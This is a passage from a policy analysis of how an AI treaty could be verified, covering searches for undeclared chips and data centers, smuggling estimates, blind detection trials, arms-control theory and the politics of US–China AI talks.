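The trial would score the protection of secrets separately. Beforehand, the host would set up 40 facts to keep from the inspectors, such as which of ten invented customers was renting a hall, or which of ten arrangements connected its servers. After the last visit, a separate team of analysts would question the inspectors, study their notes, photographs and testers, and guess each fact. Random guessing would get about four right. Nine or more correct answers would count as a leak, because that would happen by luck less than 2 percent of the time. The analysts should include people who know the business,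 because an expert may learn a lot from details that would mean little to a diplomat, such as the sound of the cooling fans.

The first round should use hired teams rather than rival governments, because a government that had thought of an excellent way to cheat would have strong reason to keep it secret in a rehearsal. The teams should start from former smugglers' methods and the Super Micro indictment. Rival governments could host each other in a second round, which would test whether their staff can work together under suspicion.

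## Looking for chips and data centers that nobody declared

A state could open every declared data center to inspectors and still train a forbidden model in a building they do not know about. Better monitoring of the declared sites would not help, so a treaty that bans secret training anywhere in a country needs a way to search for undeclared compute (chips or data centers that the state has not reported to the verifier).

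Searching is harder than inspecting because the verifier has no list to sample from. But in the example used so far, it only has to find a stock of 5,000 chips before they finish three months of training. The best evidence on whether outsiders could do that comes from smuggling, because smugglers have been hiding AI chips from the US government for years.

### Ways to search

Chip accounting starts at the factory. One Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). The verifier takes the number of chips made and subtracts those it can account for:

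unexplained chips = chips made − unsold stock − chips confirmed at customers − chips confirmed destroyed

The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, shows what such a calculation can reveal. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at its sites, according to press reports cited in *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. The missing 50,000 would be ten times the violation in the example. Investigators can use the gap to decide whom to question, but it does not prove smuggling, and Epoch AI says it is possible that none of the missing chips reached China.

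Satellites can find large sites. Epoch AI uses satellite images and building permits to estimate the power and computing capacity of the largest AI data centers. It estimates that in November 2026 its database covered about 45 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 78 percent. The database concentrates on the biggest sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, so the missing capacity is not necessarily hidden. But a list with so much missing cannot show that a country has no secret site. Power records cannot show this either, because 5,000 chips at 1.4 kilowatts each need about 7 megawatts, which an ordinary factory could also use.

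Intelligence agencies can search without the other state's permission. In 2025 Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly put tracking devices in chip shipments they considered likely to end up in China, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). The Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommends that US agencies develop their own ways to monitor AI compute abroad. However, Baker and colleagues note that third parties cannot easily check intelligence findings. A government that publishes its evidence may also lose the source.

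Insiders could reveal a secret site through interviews or a whistleblower program. Suppose that 200 people know about it and each has a 1 percent chance per year of telling the verifier. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one talks is 87 percent within a year, but about 40 percent within three months. If each has a 0.1 percent chance per year, the one-year figure drops to 18 percent. A state would choose loyal staff and frighten the rest, so 18 percent may be closer to the truth.

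### How researchers estimate smuggling

Smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, according to an estimate that Tavenner cites without naming its source. Epoch AI's median estimate is 466,000 chips. Many were newer than the H100, so together they had the computing power of about 660,000 H100s, roughly a third of China's AI compute and 3 percent of the world's.

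Epoch AI reached its figure by combining two estimates. One starts from indictments and press reports of chips leaving legitimate supply chains. These allegations add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, about 90 percent of them from two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed. Epoch AI reduces the total to account for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then increases it to account for undetected smuggling.

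The second adjustment, for smuggling that went undetected, matters most. If 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents reached China and outsiders detected a quarter of all smuggling, the true total would be 600,000. It would be 1.5 million at a detection rate of 10 percent and under 190,000 at 80 percent. Epoch AI uses a median rate of 25 percent, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its main text gives a range of 10 to 80 percent, but a note gives 10 to 60 percent.

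The other estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by how many chips each sells. For 2024, the researchers assume there were between 38 and 150 sellers, most selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. If 75 sellers each sold 1,600 chips, they would sell 120,000 altogether. If 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, the total number smuggled would be about 146,000.

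CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank's report, had earlier estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Its evidence included 132 online listings for restricted chips, although CNAS considered the sellers' stock figures unreliable. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended the estimate to 2025. Epoch AI compares these results with its own, giving 90 percent confidence intervals.

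| Period | Earlier estimate of chips smuggled | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) |
| 2025 | 216,000 (123,000 to 388,000) | 280,000 (110,000 to 751,000) |
| Both years | 378,000 (191,000 to 1,012,000) | 466,000 (211,000 to 1,086,000) |

The estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed much of the CNAS method for counting sales. Some smuggling cases also appear in both halves of Epoch AI's calculation.

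C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found in open records that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were part of larger contracts, and most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defense industry. C4ADS also traced 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. At $50,000 per chip, that would be about 270 chips. Together, the two findings cover less than 0.1 percent of Epoch AI's total. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the problem, because it counted only chips that the records mention explicitly.

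C4ADS also found that Megaspeed, which imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, has a complicated set of owners who may have ties to China. This could help investigators decide where to look, but it does not show where the missing chips are.

Comparing two countries' customs records can reveal much larger flows. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The $3.2 billion gap is enough to buy about 64,000 chips at $50,000 each. Smuggling would explain the gap, but so might differences in how the two countries record goods that pass through a third. Procurement documents published by China's armed forces also show them acquiring advanced US chips, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for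 Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*.

### A large leak that outsiders noticed

A skeptic can point out that 466,000 chips crossed borders despite US law, enough for more than 90 violations of the size in the example. Discovery was also slow. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors announced charges about ten months after the alleged spring 2025 shipments, long enough for a three-month training run to finish. But US officials had put a hold on shipments to the buyer before the charges, so they knew earlier than the public did.

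Supporters of a treaty can reply that journalists, prosecutors and analysts noticed much of the leak without inspecting anything inside China. They identified companies, routes and prices, which is enough to roughly estimate the total. Epoch AI adds that smuggling is easier to detect than to stop, because catching a repeat offender exposes earlier deals. Evidence of those deals helps build a case against the smuggler but does less to stop a training run.

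Under a treaty, undeclared chips would be harder to find in some ways and easier in others. Selling restricted chips is not illegal in China, so dealers advertise, and journalists can count them. A secret state program would not need to advertise. But a state that signed a treaty would have to declare its chips and admit inspectors, and chipmakers could be required to account for every sale. The smuggling record is good evidence that outsiders can notice tens of thousands of missing chips, but weak evidence that they can find a particular cluster within three months, because most of it concerns chips on their way to China and little of it shows where they ended up.

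The smuggling figures also leave out chips that Chinese companies use abroad. The Shanghai start-up INF Tech remotely used around 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips through an Indonesian data center, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report described by Carnegie Endowment (2026). US export rules generally allow this. A treaty between two states would therefore need either cooperation from the countries that host such data centers or a way to search in those countries too.

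### When the same chips can do more

The number of chips worth searching for will fall as algorithms improve. Suppose that a dangerous model takes 10^26 operations to train, and that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would then need

10^26 / (10,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds

or about 290 days. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the same capability would take a ninth as many operations two years later, and the cluster could reach it in about 32 days. Alternatively, about 1,100 chips could do the job in the original 290 days.

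The result depends heavily on the assumption that efficiency triples each year. After two years, training would take about 72 days if efficiency doubled each year instead, and less than 12 days if it increased fivefold each year.

A shorter run also gives the verifier less time to find it. If 200 insiders each have a 1 percent chance per year of talking, the chance of a leak falls from about 80 percent over a 290-day run to 16 percent over a 32-day run. Scher and Thiergart cite improving algorithms as a reason indirect monitoring may fail against a determined cheater.

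Negotiators could lower the threshold every year, but that would eventually bring small clusters under the treaty. In 290 days, 100 chips could exceed the strict limit of 10^24 operations in MIRI's draft treaty.

A more optimistic reply is that a hidden cluster would fall behind as long as the declared projects keep growing. The United Nations notes that the compute used to train the most advanced models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, which would be a 16-fold increase in two years. A treaty that froze the declared projects would remove this disadvantage for the cheater.

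### Estimates of how much a state could hide

The most detailed published estimates come from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to control AI development together. The project's analysis of covert programs estimates that China could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute (80 percent confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and that both governments carry out their plans competently. A reader quotes it in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*.

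Epoch AI's figures imply a world stock of about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which would put the range at about 22,000 to 310,000. Even the low end is more than four times the 5,000-chip violation in the example, so by this estimate a treaty that had to find a violation of that size would fail.

The scenario treats the risk as tolerable because a project of that size is expected to progress slowly. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports the scenario's estimate that the two governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The article is not an independent check, because its writer contributed some of the scenario's text.

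The percentages are also shares of different totals. *Introducing Plan A* treats the missing 1.5 percent as a share of China's chips, which would be about 30,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The analysis the reader quotes uses a share of the world's chips, and its upper limit is ten times as high. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing the same plan, write that about 99 percent of AI compute is in large data centers that states could declare. One percent of the world's compute would still be about 220,000 H100-equivalents.

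The claim that a covert project would need a decade depends on controlling algorithms as well as chips. In the scenario, the two governments slow algorithmic progress and let declared projects add compute, because a covert project can copy algorithms but not chips. One critic in the discussion of *AI 2040* argues that researchers may still discover and publish a method that needs only modest hardware. *Additional research for Plan A* says that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that substantial uncertainty remains.

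A treaty negotiator would need to know, for several cluster sizes, how likely searchers are to find a project within a set time. None of these figures gives that probability. An estimate that a decisive advantage would take a decade to reach is also of little use for assessing a three-month run that produces a useful cyberweapon.

### Training spread over many small sites

A state could avoid building one conspicuous data center by dividing the work among many buildings. Suppose it splits 5,000 chips evenly among 50 sites, so that the 100 chips at each site together use about 140 kilowatts. No single site would stand out in a satellite image, but the sites would have to exchange data, and the state would need staff at all of them.

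MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that inspectors could use those connections. Under its proposed agreement, the United States and China could inspect random or suspicious sites. An operator could disguise the traffic, but evidence at one site might still lead inspectors to the others. MIRI concludes that combining several methods would make it "highly unlikely" that an evader could keep the operation secret, but gives no probability.

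Spreading hidden chips across 50 sites can backfire if finding one site exposes them all. If each site has an independent 2 percent chance of discovery, the chance of finding at least one is 64 percent. Suppose a single large site would have a 40 percent chance of discovery. Dispersal would then help the cheater only if the chance at each small site were below about 1 percent. But if people at each site knew nothing about the other sites, the cheater might lose only 2 percent of its chips from one discovery.

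Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible*, conclude that cloud providers could probably detect developers who split a large job into smaller ones, given realistic assumptions about what providers can observe. This is encouraging for commercial rules, where the provider wants to obey the law, but a state that owns the provider could tell it to ignore the splitting.

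### Existing stocks and chips made in China

Chip accounting works best if it starts before the chips leave the factory, but a treaty would begin with millions already in use. Chinese companies have legally bought over 460,000 H100-equivalents from foreign suppliers, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. Sellers' records would help trace these, but smuggled chips are harder to trace because the last reliable record may be an invoice to a shell company. A state could declare most of its stock and keep some of the smuggled chips for a secret project.

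A treaty could offer a period in which states may declare smuggled chips without punishment. That would encourage honest governments to complete their inventories, but a government planning to cheat would still hide its chips. Chips fail and become less competitive as they age, so an undeclared stock is most dangerous in the first few years, when the accounting would be least complete.

China's own production is easier to monitor in one respect, because it is still small. Huawei will probably make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s (a recent Nvidia chip) in 2026, compared with 6.89 million from American companies, according to Institute for Progress estimates cited by Feith. To hide the equivalent of 5,000 B300s, Huawei would have to divert between 3 and 8 percent of a year's output.

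Outsiders could easily miss a diversion of that size, because the gap between the low and high estimates is 98,000, almost 20 times the amount hidden. To detect it, inspectors would need production records and regular access to Chinese chip factories. The AI Futures Project's plan includes auditors in both countries' supply chains, and *Introducing Plan A* calls control of the chip supply "easy" because so few companies design and make AI chips. The small number helps, but Chinese factories would have to give a rival's auditors access they have never had to give before.

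### Balancing a chipmaker's books

One useful demonstration would be to match everything a chipmaker produced with what its customers hold. The accounts would have to be very accurate, because if the company had sold 5 million chips, 5,000 missing chips would be only 0.1 percent of the total.

That many working chips could be hidden just by reporting them as broken. At the 0.45 percent annual replacement rate found at the American supercomputing center, about 22,500 of the 5 million would fail each year. The company would have to collect them or let auditors watch them being destroyed. Factories also throw away chips that fail their first tests. If a factory made a million chips and reported that 80 percent worked when 81 percent did, it could divert 10,000 working chips.

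For the test, a chipmaker, its factory and several large customers would open their records to independent auditors. Neutral umpires would prepare 28 sets of accounts, each covering one type of chip over a fixed period, and secretly arrange for 5,000 chips to go missing from half of them. They could label good chips as rejects, falsely record chips as scrapped, invent a customer or count the same chips at two sites. The auditors would sample the customers' real servers with the powered-on challenge described earlier and have 30 days to identify the false accounts.

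If the auditors caught all 14 false accounts, they could be 95 percent confident of catching at least 80 percent of similar ones. The umpires should also report how many of the 14 honest accounts the auditors flagged, and how many chips those honest accounts left unexplained. If honest accounts usually left 20,000 chips unexplained, the method would be too imprecise for this treaty, even if the auditors guessed correctly.

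### A blind search for a hidden cluster

A government that supports verification could hide working clusters on its own territory and invite another country's agencies and independent analysts to find them. It would not have to buy chips, because it could borrow clusters that its laboratories were about to install anyway.

Umpires would divide the territory into 18 regions and secretly choose nine to contain a cluster. The host could put 5,000 chips in a new building, hide them in an existing factory, or spread them across 50 small sites. It would try to disguise the purchases, power connections and network traffic. The searchers would not know how many regions held a cluster. They would have 90 days after the chips started running to name a location, and a wrong location would count as a false alarm.

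If the searchers found all nine clusters in time, they could be 95 percent confident that their detection rate was at least 70 percent against similar hiding methods. If they found three, the rate might be high enough to deter some cheaters, but it could be as low as about 10 percent. The umpires should publish the results for each hiding method and the day the searchers found each cluster. Intelligence agencies could take part without revealing their sources, because the umpires would need only the location and the date.

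Whistleblowing would be almost impossible to test in an exercise, because the host's employees would know it wasn't real and would have neither a guilty conscience nor a reason to fear punishment. Past secret weapons programs are probably a better guide to how often insiders talk, though that record leaves out undiscovered programs.

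## What a successful demonstration would still leave unsettled

If every trial proposed so far succeeded, including the blind search for hidden clusters, governments would have good evidence that a verifier could detect cheating. They would still not know whether states would accept the access that detection requires, or whether detection would lead to a response strong enough to deter a violator. People arguing about AI treaties often conflate these three claims.

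Technical demonstrations show mainly whether violations can be detected. The methods they test can also make access easier to accept by limiting what inspectors learn, and can leave more time to respond by detecting violations earlier. But no test can show that a particular government will admit the inspectors or act on what they find.

### Why a state with nothing to hide might refuse inspectors

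Inspectors who confirm that a military base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this conflict between transparency and security is the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement.

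The two political scientists use a mathematical model in which one state might arm in secret and another monitors it. If we ignore the discount that states apply to future gains, an agreement can hold only if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the largest reward the monitoring state can offer for complying, *G* is the gain from a successful violation, and *k* is the cost of attempting a violation. The left side is the reward a cheater should expect to lose, and the right side is the gain it should expect.

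For illustration, let *S* be 10, *G* 50 and *k* 1. If a secret effort has a 10 percent chance of success per period, monitoring must detect at least 33 percent of efforts. If the chance of success doubles to 20 percent and nothing else changes, the requirement rises to 88 percent. If detecting more than 60 percent of efforts would expose too many military secrets, states could control the slower technology but not the faster one. The model also assumes a successful violation soon becomes public and the cheater then loses its reward. A secretly trained AI model might stay secret, so monitoring would have to be even better.

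Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's clearest example of a state that refused access for reasons other than cheating. It had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The inspectors needed to search Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the office that ran his personal security and had hidden the weapons programs. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his refusal as a sign that he had weapons to hide.

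A state may also refuse inspections to hide weakness. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of its forces partly because they would have shown the French how little Britain could do to defend them. A state with fewer working AI chips than its rivals believe would have a similar reason to keep inspectors out.

Some agreements have avoided the conflict. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited large warships, which took years to build and were hard to hide, so spies could count them. For the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then concluded that it could not accept them on its own soil. Its negotiators later devised a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type, without revealing the design of permitted ones.

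That sensor is a good precedent for hoping that technology can make access acceptable. But Soviet leaders had also decided that their military's objections had more to do with hiding incompetence than protecting secrets, so the sensor was not the only reason they accepted access. The theory also doesn't explain why, in the dispute over the 150-kiloton test limit, Washington put off an exchange of data that could have resolved much of its concern.

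### Battleships, fermenters and data centers

How severe the conflict is depends on the technology. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws on work by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe about two features that matter. One is how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. If they can't, the verifier has to look more closely. The other is how widely the armed forces and industry use the technology. The more widely they use it, the more unrelated secrets a close look will expose.

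Missiles in silos are relatively easy to control because they are large, fixed and distinctive. Biotechnology is much harder to control, because a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may contain trade secrets. Both problems arose with anti-satellite weapons during the Cold War, when three rounds of talks failed. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and American officials feared that inspections would reveal too much about their other space systems.

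Daley places AI data centers between missile silos and biotechnology. Which they resemble more depends on what the treaty asks the verifier to establish.

| Question for the verifier | Can outsiders answer it alone? | What closer access might expose |
|---|---|---|
| Does a large data center exist? | Often | Little |
| Are the declared chips in their racks? | No | The site's layout and how much compute the state can mobilize |
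| Has anyone used them for forbidden training? | No | Military work, users' data and training methods |
| Does a model lack a dangerous ability? | No | The weights, if evaluators need to retrain the model |

A rule about the size of data centers is therefore most like the naval treaties, although a battleship took years to build and a training run takes only months. A rule about what the chips do faces a problem more like the one with fermenters. The comparison gives good reason to doubt that states could control all military uses of AI, since military software may look the same as civilian software. It is a weaker argument against limits on large training runs, which need thousands of chips in places inspectors can visit.

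### When better analysis exposes more secrets

Daley argues that better analysis could make an agreement harder to reach, even though it could let the verifier learn more from less access. Software that can recognize a forbidden training run in a stream of chip reports can also reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments and how reliable a country's computing system is. The verifier could store the reports and analyze them again years later with better software. If the inspected state responds by handing over less data, the verifier's remaining doubts lead it to demand more access, which revives the fear of espionage.

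Daley gives no case in which a better instrument prevented an agreement, and the Cold War provides a counterexample. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better satellites. By then, Soviet missiles had also become easier to tell apart from space rockets. But satellites did not depend on data from the host. Daley's argument is more convincing for records that the host has to supply, and most methods for checking how chips are used require such records.

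The main reply is that the verifier does not need the records themselves. Baker and colleagues see unique potential in methods that keep the host's information confidential, such as re-running work in a sealed facility. Hourly reports from 10,000 chips would give the verifier 87.6 million reports a year, whereas a sealed facility that gave one pass or fail a day for the whole site would give it 365 answers. Even a few answers could reveal a lot if the verifier chose the questions freely, since 20 yes-or-no questions can pick out one possibility among a million. The parties would therefore have to fix the questions in advance.

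Such designs reduce the conflict but do not end it. Daley cites research that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but says this research does not show that a whole system would withstand a hostile state. A treaty's safeguards also cannot control what intelligence agencies infer from other sources. Coe and Vaynman suggest giving access to a third party that reports only whether a state has complied. Both sides would have to trust the third party to report honestly and keep spies out, which the inspections in Iraq showed can be difficult.

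### Detecting a violation in time to respond

If a state has already trained and copied a forbidden model, discovering the violation may come too late to matter. For a response to work, three delays must add up to less than the time the violator needs:

detection + agreement on the facts + response < time to a decisive advantage

Suppose a state secretly trains a model on 5,000 chips for 90 days and needs another 30 to turn it into a decisive advantage. Other governments need 30 days to inspect the site and agree that a violation has happened, and another 30 for their response to take effect. That leaves 60 days for detection. If the verifier makes one independent check a week, and each has a 25 percent chance of exposing the run, it can make eight checks and has a 90 percent chance of detecting the run.

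The table changes these assumptions and also shows what would happen if each check were twice as good.

| Assumptions | Days left for detection | Chance of timely detection at 25% per check | At 50% per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 60 | 90% | 99.6% |
| The accused state drags out the dispute by 30 days | 30 | 68% | 94% |
| Better algorithms cut training to 30 days | 0 | None | None |
| Training takes 30 days, but governments agree on the facts in 10 | 20 | 44% | 75% |

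Better checks can make up for a long dispute, but not if the training run ends before anyone can respond. If efficiency tripled each year, as in the earlier example, a 90-day run would take only 30 days a year later, and governments would have to decide faster. Daley recommends monitoring during training, a rapid procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and penalties that range from stricter inspections to loss of market access. Agreeing on the penalties beforehand would save time after a violation.

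The response also has to stop the run or reduce the value of the model. If other governments detected the run on day 60, agreed on the facts by day 90 and then began a 90-day run of their own, they would finish on day 180, two months after the violator gained its advantage.

Governments may also choose not to respond to violations. NIPP (2026), a US think tank that is skeptical of arms control, argues that Washington tends to avoid confronting violators and keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped, because it wants to protect the negotiating process. In the dispute over the 150-kiloton limit, Washington made the opposite mistake and repeatedly accused Moscow on weak evidence. Under an AI treaty, failing to confront violators would encourage cheating, and poorly supported accusations would give an honest state less reason to comply.

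An agreement can still have value when the response to a violation is slow. Coe and Vaynman show that if monitoring could be perfect without affecting the military balance, states could reach a deal however quickly one of them could arm. If one did arm, the other would notice at once and be no worse off than without a deal. For this to hold for AI, a state that has paused its own projects must also be able to restart them without falling behind.

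A test of sensors cannot settle how long it would take to gain a decisive advantage, which is the least certain figure in the scenario. If it took ten years, as the AI Futures Project estimates for a small covert project, all the delays in the table would be tolerable. If a secret model could disable a rival's defenses within days of completion, even the original assumptions would be too optimistic.

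### What Washington and Beijing have said

The White House and the Chinese State Council each announced the September 2026 dialogue on AI in almost the same words. Neither passage quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* mentions verification or funding for verification research.

The testing methods that Treasury Secretary Bessent expects the two countries to share could help negotiators write a rule on safety tests. But these methods would not let either government check whether the other had tested the model it later deployed.

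In September 2025, President Trump told the United Nations that his administration would help enforce the ban on biological weapons "by pioneering an AI verification system", the Carnegie Endowment reports. He was proposing to use AI to check for biological weapons, not to verify limits on AI. But biology is hard to verify for many of the same reasons as AI, so a government that thinks verification can work for biology has less reason to call it impossible for AI.

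But the pledge is weak evidence of a change in policy. Before making it, the US had opposed a verification system for the biological weapons ban for more than two decades, and the White House released no document explaining the plan, according to The Trench's *a very thin gruel indeed*.

Public bodies have a role in both NIST's planned private evaluations and Lucid Computing's proposed testbed, but neither project resembles the Pentagon's Vela Uniform program, which used real nuclear explosions to test a method of evasion.

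### Developing the tools before deciding on limits

*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a 2026 Institute for Progress proposal by Fist, Khan and colleagues, responds to the AI company employees who called for preparations to slow automated AI development. Fist, Khan and colleagues are not sure that the benefits of slowing down would outweigh the harms. But they recommend that the US government accelerate the development of verification technology before it decides whether it wants a treaty, so that states that distrust one another could make an agreement if they came to want one. They looked for policies that would cost little or bring clear benefits even if the risks proved unlikely.

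The history of the test ban supports starting early. Daley recounts that an international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the monitoring system for the comprehensive ban. He warns that two decades would be too long for AI and suggests short rounds of testing, which could begin as separate national or unofficial exercises. Political opportunities may also be brief. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026), Vaynman argues in her latest book that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible. A government could use such an opening only if the tools were ready.

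Another part of the Institute for Progress plan could work against an agreement. Fist and colleagues want the United States to extend its lead over China, partly to gain leverage in negotiations. A bigger lead might persuade China to negotiate, but it might also make the United States less willing to. Daley points out that a state expecting a decisive and lasting advantage has little reason to accept monitoring that could weaken it.

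Their preferred way of slowing down is to encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest automated research to safer work. This would also be hard to verify between states, because a rival would have to find out what the chips were being used for, which is much harder than counting them.

### A technical objection or a stand-in for opposition

Some critics would reject limits even if verification worked. NIPP argues in another essay that arms control is designed to count and cap weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose capability and the real contest is over computing power, chip factories, talent and energy. No demonstration could refute the view that a country should try to win that contest. The essay is less persuasive as an argument about verification, because inspectors can count chips and chip factories.

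Better verification tools would also do little to answer President Trump's stated objection. After the September summit, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership, according to The Straits Times. A reply would have to address whether limits would make the United States lose its lead. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* similarly argues that, in arms control generally, adversaries must be open to a deal in principle before anyone can seriously consider how to enforce it.

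When critics do cite verification, their motive may not be clear from the argument alone. Daley notes that opponents of a nuclear test ban could assume the conditions that made it easiest to muffle an explosion in a cavity, while supporters could stress how difficult muffling would be. Both sides were making real technical claims. A critic's conduct before and after a verification test is better evidence of motive.

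Someone whose doubts are mainly technical should be willing to say in advance what result would change their mind, and should support fair tests, because a failure would strengthen their case. A critic who uses verification as a stand-in for other objections to a treaty has reason to keep the standard vague, oppose the research, or demand something new after each success. One new demand is weak evidence of this, since researchers do discover new attacks. Repeated demands are more suspicious if the critic offers no evidence that the proposed evasion would work and rejects every chance to test it.

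Refusing access is weaker evidence of a violation, as Iraq showed, because a state may be protecting unrelated secrets. A government can show that its concern about secrecy is sincere by offering inspectors another way to answer their question. A government's demands for access are more credible if it would accept the same inspections at home.

Supporters of limits, like opponents, can argue about verification even when their position doesn't depend on it. A group might back a treaty whatever the tests showed, just as an opponent might reject every treaty. The group could show that the evidence matters to it by naming a test result that would make it abandon a proposed rule.

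Either government could make its position clearer at little cost by lending a few racks of chips, with all secrets removed, for one of the trials described earlier and agreeing on the pass mark beforehand. If a government called AI limits unverifiable but refused to do even this, that would be some evidence that verification was not its main objection.
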